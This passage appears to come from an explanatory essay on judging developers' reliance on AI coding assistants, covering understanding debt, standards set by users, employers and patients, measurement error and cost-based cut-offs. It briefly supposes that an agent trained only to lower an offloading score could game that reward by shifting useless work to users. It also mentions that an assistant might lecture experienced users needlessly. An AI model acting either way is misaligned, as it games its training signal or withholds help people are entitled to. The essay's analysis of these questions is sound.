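A researcher could study problems that appear only after months, as Daniel's did, by randomly assigning people to different ways of using AI and testing them much later. She would have to keep track of people who leave their jobs, because developers who struggle with their programs may be more likely to leave. She would also need to record later changes to each program, because even Ruth could fail a later test if colleagues had rewritten her date handling.

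*Epistemological Debt* (Ginac, 2026) describes both this second kind of ignorance and Daniel's. The title refers to the share of a system's behaviour that none of its maintainers can currently explain. Some maintainers never understood the code because they delegated it. Others understood an earlier version, but AI-generated changes have made their knowledge out of date. In Ginac's example, an engineer approves a series of generated changes to a payment service she designed. When customers are charged twice, she looks where her original design could have failed, but the fault is somewhere else.

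Ginac proposes a test of whether organisations that rely more on AI take longer to find the causes of unfamiliar failures. He says nobody has carried it out. Researchers would match organisations on system complexity, staff turnover and experience, and how easily staff can see what the systems are doing. They would measure reliance by the share of accepted code changes that AI wrote or largely drafted.

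They would test understanding directly, without AI. Maintainers would explain part of a system, predict what a change would do and find a deliberately inserted fault. If a maintainer failed but then succeeded when told to check the code, Ginac would attribute the failure to inattention rather than a lack of knowledge.

When a real failure occurred, researchers would measure how long the organisation took to find the cause after noticing the failure. Ginac predicts that organisations with high reliance will take longer, but only for failures that none of the maintainers involved understood beforehand. He doesn't expect these organisations to be slower to notice failures, because noticing them depends mostly on monitoring.

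His claim would be wrong if maintainers in high-reliance and low-reliance organisations understood their systems equally well. It would also be wrong if one group understood less but took no longer to find the causes of failures, or if factors such as complexity, turnover or the severity of the failures explained the whole difference. Stating these results in advance is a strength, because slow repairs alone could have many causes.

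Matching is still weaker than random assignment. Organisations under severe deadline pressure may adopt AI more heavily and also leave their staff less time to learn the system, and Ginac doesn't list deadlines as a factor to control for. He also suggests a comparison within one organisation, of how well the same maintainer finds faults in code she worked out herself and in code that changed without her. This comparison removes differences in general skill, but people may delegate the code they already find hardest to understand.

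Studying only unfamiliar failures could also hide the harm that Ginac expects. Even a simple fault may count as unfamiliar in a high-reliance organisation because nobody knows the code, while only the strangest faults, which may take longest to diagnose, would count in a low-reliance one. Researchers could reduce this problem by also comparing all failures, or by inserting similar faults into every organisation's test systems and timing how long maintainers take to find them.

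## Choosing which outcome counts and where to draw the line

To judge a developer's reliance on AI, someone has to choose the outcomes that matter and decide how much of each is enough. Even if an experiment proved that relying on AI lowered her understanding of her program, this would not show that she relied on it too much. She may not have needed to understand the program, or she may have needed something else more.

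### One program, three uses

Suppose Leah uses a coding agent to build a page where patients pay for appointments by card. She finishes in three hours instead of the 11 she would have needed without AI. The program passes all its tests. Leah correctly answers three of ten questions about the program. She also takes a test on general ideas about payments, such as how to avoid charging a card twice, before and after the project, and her score doesn't change.

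| Outcome | Leah's result | Throwaway prototype | Payment system she must maintain | Course exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Passes all tests | More than enough | Necessary, but not sufficient | Worth little by itself |
| Time saved | 8 hours | The main benefit | Welcome, but small beside the cost of a bad failure | Worth little, since practice takes time |
| Understanding | 3 of 10 | Not needed | Too low | Too low for her to explain her work |
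| Skill gained | None | Not needed | Welcome, but not required | The purpose of the exercise |
| Judgement | | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance | Overreliance |

Leah overrelied on AI for both the payment system and the course exercise, but the remedies differ. For the payment system, she could spend an afternoon studying the program, or the clinic could give it to a colleague who already knows it. In the course, a colleague can't learn for her, and memorising which file contains the refund function won't teach her to write one.

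Someone can also understand a system without gaining skill from building it. An engineer who has built ten payment systems may understand this one thoroughly and learn nothing from it. That would be fine for the clinic. As a course exercise, it would be a waste of her time, though it would have been nearly as wasteful without AI.

A program's use can change after its author has finished it. If the clinic's managers like the prototype and connect it to real cards, they will have a payment system whose author can answer three questions out of ten. Leah did nothing wrong when she built it, but the clinic should check her understanding again before any patient pays through the page.

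### Who sets the standard

Padmakumar and colleagues hold that whether reliance is appropriate depends on the user's goal. Leah usually knows better than anyone what her program is for, and a researcher can ask her before she starts. Judging reliance by her goal also respects her right to care more about some of her work than the rest. But if she only wants to finish by six o'clock, handing everything to the agent serves that goal and could never count as overreliance, even if the page will take real payments.

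Anthropic writes in *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which describes how it wants its AI model Claude to behave, that "acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection." For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. The case is different if the person has said that they want to improve their abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in their interest. This standard distinguishes what a user wants in the moment from what they would stand by later, and it doesn't assume that everyone should learn to program.

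But nobody can observe what Leah would endorse on reflection. An assistant that receives a one-line request for a refund function knows little about her plans, so it may lecture someone who has written a hundred such functions, or help a student avoid the work she enrolled to do. Her answer also depends on when she reflects. If the page charges patients twice, she will probably wish she had studied the code, but if nothing goes wrong, she may be glad she didn't bother. A fairer question would be what she would endorse beforehand if she knew the risks.

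OpenAI's counterpart to the constitution, the Model Spec, has a section on people's ties to the wider world. It instructs models to support users' autonomy and not to make decisions for them, for example when a user asks whether to leave a partner (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* explain that the section discourages isolation and emotional reliance on the assistant. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* reports that the company has added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. Leah could have no emotional attachment to an assistant and still be unable to maintain the code it wrote, so these rules don't settle her case.

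OpenAI comes closer to it when explaining why its models need default instructions. Someone who asks for code might want a detailed explanation or only code that runs, and the model can't always tell which. OpenAI therefore sets defaults that users and companies building on its models can override, which leaves the choice largely to them. This wording dates from October 2025, and OpenAI has since revised its Model Spec, most recently in August 2026.

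Both documents describe intentions, and both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as described. The companies also have a commercial interest in how much people use their products. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on its site that doesn't benefit them. To find out whether either company succeeds, someone would still have to measure how much people rely on its models and what they get out of it.

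An employer or teacher can set the standard before the work begins and apply it to everyone. The clinic pays for repairs, so it has a reason to weigh future problems against the hours Leah saves today, and a teacher knows which skills the next course will require. They may also be able to build their standard into the assistant, since Anthropic lets businesses that deploy Claude restrict or adjust its default behaviour. But their interests can differ from the user's. A clinic that employs Leah for only a year may be content for her to work fast without learning the skills she will need in her next job.

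The patients also have a strong claim, because they bear the harm when a payment fails and can't inspect the code. But they are hard to consult, and a patient has little reason to ask for less than complete understanding unless she considers what that would require. Patients need somebody to find the fault quickly, but it doesn't have to be Leah. Their standard therefore applies to the whole team, which can meet it even if Leah falls short.

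One workable arrangement is to let those who bear the consequences of a failure set a minimum, and let the user decide how much more to learn. The clinic would require that somebody be able to diagnose payment failures, a teacher would require the skill that the course promises, and the prototype would have no minimum. However, if the clinic doesn't have to compensate its patients, it may set the minimum too low.

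### When the test measures the wrong thing

The clinic has chosen understanding as its standard, but nobody can observe understanding directly, so it has to use a quiz score instead. Where the two differ, the judgement about reliance may be wrong. Guerdan, Holstein and Wu (2022) call this gap outcome measurement error in *Under-reliance or misalignment?*, which is about AI systems that advise people on decisions, such as whether a judge should detain a defendant before trial.

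These systems may predict whether police will arrest the defendant again, because arrests are on record. The judge is concerned with the broader risk to society and may regard a young defendant as less culpable. Suppose the system rates a 17-year-old as high risk, the judge releases him anyway, and police later arrest him for a minor offence. She underrelied by the usual definition, because she overrode a correct prediction, but she may have been right by the standard she was trying to apply. Guerdan and colleagues warn that correcting such "underreliance" could push judges to abandon sound judgement. A RAIR or RSR calculated from arrest records would contain the same error.

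They identify three sources of outcome measurement error. Each can also affect judgements about code:

- The measurement covers the wrong thing. A child-welfare tool in Allegheny County predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. Social workers sometimes overrode it, partly because they were more concerned with the child's immediate safety. Similarly, a quiz may ask where a program stores its reminders when the clinic needs someone who can find out why it sends them twice.
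- Earlier decisions change the outcome. An investigation may connect a family with support that prevents abuse. If the clinic assigns a senior engineer to every program whose author did badly on the quiz, those programs may fail less often, and poor understanding will look harmless.
- The outcome is visible only in some cases. A bank can see whether people repay a loan only if it lends to them. The clinic can see whether a developer is able to repair her program only if it breaks, which is why Daniel's work seemed fine for three months.

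Even a fairly accurate test can misjudge a lot of people. Suppose 100 developers all use AI heavily, and 20 of them can't maintain their programs. A quiz that classifies nine in ten people correctly in each group will fail 18 of the 20, but also 8 of the other 80. Of the 26 developers whom the clinic would call overreliant, almost a third could maintain their programs. The clinic could estimate this error by asking a sample of developers, including some who passed the quiz, to repair a deliberately inserted fault.

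### The underreliance that a quiz misses

A developer who hands too much work to AI may answer questions about the code wrongly. One who uses AI too little usually loses something a quiz doesn't measure, such as time or extra features. Naomi avoided AI and answered nine out of ten quiz questions correctly, but she delivered her page a week late, and her score doesn't reflect the delay.

Suppose that with an assistant she would have delivered the page on time and answered seven questions correctly. If the clinic needs five correct answers, she underrelied, because she spent a week getting two more correct answers that it didn't need. If it needs eight, she was right not to use the assistant in that way.

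The hard part is estimating how Naomi would have done with AI. The offloading score doesn't cover her case, because it estimates alternatives only for AI-assisted steps, and she had none. A researcher would have to decide which of Naomi's steps an assistant could have taken over, add the time needed for prompting and checking, and predict how much Naomi would still have understood. The result would depend on the assistant and how Naomi used it.

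A more reliable method would be to assign developers at random to work with or without AI and record everyone's time, correctness and understanding. The clinic would then know what people like Naomi typically gain and lose by avoiding AI, but not what she in particular would have gained or lost.

### Setting a cut-off from costs

The clinic can decide how much understanding to require by comparing the time that reliance saves with the harm it risks. If every cost is in hours, delegating work to AI is worthwhile when:

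Hours saved > increase in the chance of a failure nobody can diagnose × cost of that failure

Delegation saves Leah eight hours. Suppose a payment failure that nobody can diagnose would cause losses equivalent to 200 hours of work, counting staff time, refunds and lost bookings. Delegating is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of such a failure by less than 8 ÷ 200, or 4 percentage points. She could rebuild a failed prototype with the agent in about two hours, so delegating the prototype would be worthwhile even if it were certain to fail.

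Leah can also let the agent write the code and study it afterwards. The following table assumes that each hour of study lets her answer one more question, and that a failure nobody can diagnose becomes less likely as she learns more. The last three columns add her hours of work to the expected hours lost to such a failure, which are its probability multiplied by the hours lost if it happens.

| Correct answers | Hours of work | Chance of a failure nobody can diagnose | Total if failure costs 2 hours | Total if failure costs 50 hours | Total if failure costs 200 hours |
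|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 11% | 3.2 | 8.5 | 25.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 7% | 4.1 | 7.5 | 18.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.5% | 5.1 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 6 | 6 | 3% | 6.1 | 7.5 | 12.0 |
| 7 | 7 | 2.6% | 7.1 | 8.3 | 12.2 |

The best cut-off is the score with the lowest total. For the prototype, that is three correct answers, which Leah reaches without any study. It is five if a failure would take up 50 hours, and six for the payment system. If she wrote the payment system herself in 11 hours and still had a 1% chance of such a failure, the total would be 13 hours. Using AI and then studying the code for three hours is therefore slightly better than avoiding AI, but using AI without studying the code is much worse.

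These chances are invented. To estimate real ones, the clinic would need to compare developers' quiz scores with what happened to their programs months later, but rough estimates may be good enough. Even if every chance in the table were twice its true value, six correct answers would still be the best cut-off for the payment system.

Padmakumar and colleagues used a pass mark of 0.33 only as an illustration. To set a real one, they suggest measuring how well programmers with good long-term productivity and agency understand their code. This is easier than estimating the chance of a failure. But such programmers may understand more than their work requires, so their average score could be too high a pass mark. It would also be the same for a prototype as for a payment system.

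A total of hours also doesn't show who loses them. Leah saves the eight hours, but patients may spend an evening on the phone to their bank. The clinic could give patients' time more weight than hers, which would make a failure count for more and might raise the cut-off.

### When half the warnings are false

A company with hundreds of coding sessions a week may not want to quiz developers after every one. It might instead use a warning rule that flags sessions where the offloading score is high and the developer reused most of the AI's output directly.

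Suppose 20 of every 100 sessions are harmful, meaning that they leave a developer unable to maintain code she is responsible for. The rule flags 15 of them, but also 16 of the 80 harmless ones. Just over half of its warnings (16 of 31) are therefore false, even though it correctly classifies three-quarters of the harmful sessions and four-fifths of the harmless ones.

False warnings make up a larger share of all warnings when harm is rarer. Suppose only 20 of every 400 sessions are harmful, and the rule still flags 75% of harmful sessions and 20% of harmless ones. It will give 15 correct warnings and 76 false ones. A rule that worked well for beginners could therefore give mostly false warnings to experienced staff, simply because fewer of their sessions are harmful.

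Whether the company can accept so many false warnings depends on how it responds to warnings. If each warning leads to a ten-minute conversation about the code, 31 warnings will take about five hours, and avoiding a single failure could justify that time. If each warning requires a developer to spend eight hours rewriting her program by hand, the 16 false warnings will waste 128 hours. Using the warnings in performance reviews would be unfair, because about half of the developers flagged would have done nothing wrong.

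The company could also use the rule to decide who takes a quiz. With the quiz that classifies nine in ten people correctly, 13 or 14 of the 15 developers from harmful sessions would fail, along with one or two of the 16 others. Nearly nine in ten of those who failed would have a problem, and the company would give 31 quizzes instead of 100. But it would miss six or seven harmful sessions, compared with two if everyone took the quiz.

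This calculation assumes that the rule's errors and the quiz's errors are unrelated. If both tend to be wrong on long programs, for example, the quiz will correct fewer of the rule's errors.

False warnings can also make the correct ones less effective, since a developer who has dismissed four mistaken warnings may well dismiss the fifth.

### Feedback and the cost of recording

Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that people use the offloading score to reflect on their own reliance. Leah could compare each AI-assisted step with the estimated steps it replaced, and decide whether she needs to know how to do those steps herself. The researchers have not tested whether such feedback changes how people work or what they understand. Leah might respond by doing more of the routine steps herself, which would lower her score without teaching her anything about the program.

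Calculating the score also requires intrusive monitoring. Software that logs every keystroke and takes screenshots on a computer at the clinic could capture passwords, patients' records and private messages. The researchers used an OpenAI model to analyse the steps, so a clinic that copied their method would send descriptions of its work to another company. The freelancers chose to take part in a study, but an employee may not feel free to refuse monitoring by her employer.

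The clinic could limit the intrusion by analysing the recordings on Leah's own computer, deleting the screenshots afterwards and showing the score only to her. Keeping the score private would also make it more accurate. If her manager could see it, Leah might ask an AI for help on her phone and type the answer into her program, so the recording would show her working without AI.

### Checks before accepting code

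A company can require developers to explain AI-written code before it accepts the code. This doesn't involve recording their screens. The Explanation Gate, which required novices to explain such code, added about 16 minutes to their work.

By the same comparison, spending 16 minutes on the payment system would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a 200-hour failure by about 0.13 percentage points. For the prototype, where a failure would take up two hours, it would have to reduce the chance by about 13 points. So it makes sense to check code that handles payments, but probably not all code.

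People may learn to pass the check without understanding their programs any better. A developer can paste the question into another assistant and submit its explanation, and colleagues can tell each other which questions usually come up. If more people pass over time, the company can't tell whether they understand more unless it tests them another way, such as occasionally asking some of them to find an inserted fault. If the pass rate has risen but people find no more faults than before, the check has probably stopped measuring understanding.

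### Assistants that adjust how much they do

An assistant can also change how it helps. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version of ChatGPT for learning and critical thinking. OpenAI automatically moves people to this version if they say they are 13 to 17 or if its system estimates they are under 18. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026), the teen version includes a study mode, quizzes and study hours.

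Age is an easy way to choose a standard, and a reasonable one for homework, but only a rough guide to what someone needs. A 16-year-old may be building a throwaway prototype, and a 40-year-old may be taking a course. The system can also misjudge someone's age and give an adult a version meant for teenagers.

Padmakumar and colleagues propose using the offloading score to train agents that discourage overreliance, but they have not tried this either. If the training rewarded only a lower score, an agent could learn to leave more work to the user, including work that teaches the user nothing. Rewarding users' understanding as well would be safer. An agent might improve understanding without doing less of the work, for example by writing simpler code.

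The best evidence on assistants that do less comes from Balepur and colleagues' tic-tac-toe experiment. Students with the restricted chatbot understood more but worked more slowly and finished fewer features. That is probably a good tradeoff for a course exercise, but it is a bad one for a prototype. The study coach in the seven-week pilot was a more practical way of limiting an assistant's help.

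Neither study tested an assistant that adjusts its help to what the program is for. A simple version could ask Leah at the start whether she is building a demonstration, a system for real payments or a course exercise, and ask again if she returns to the code.
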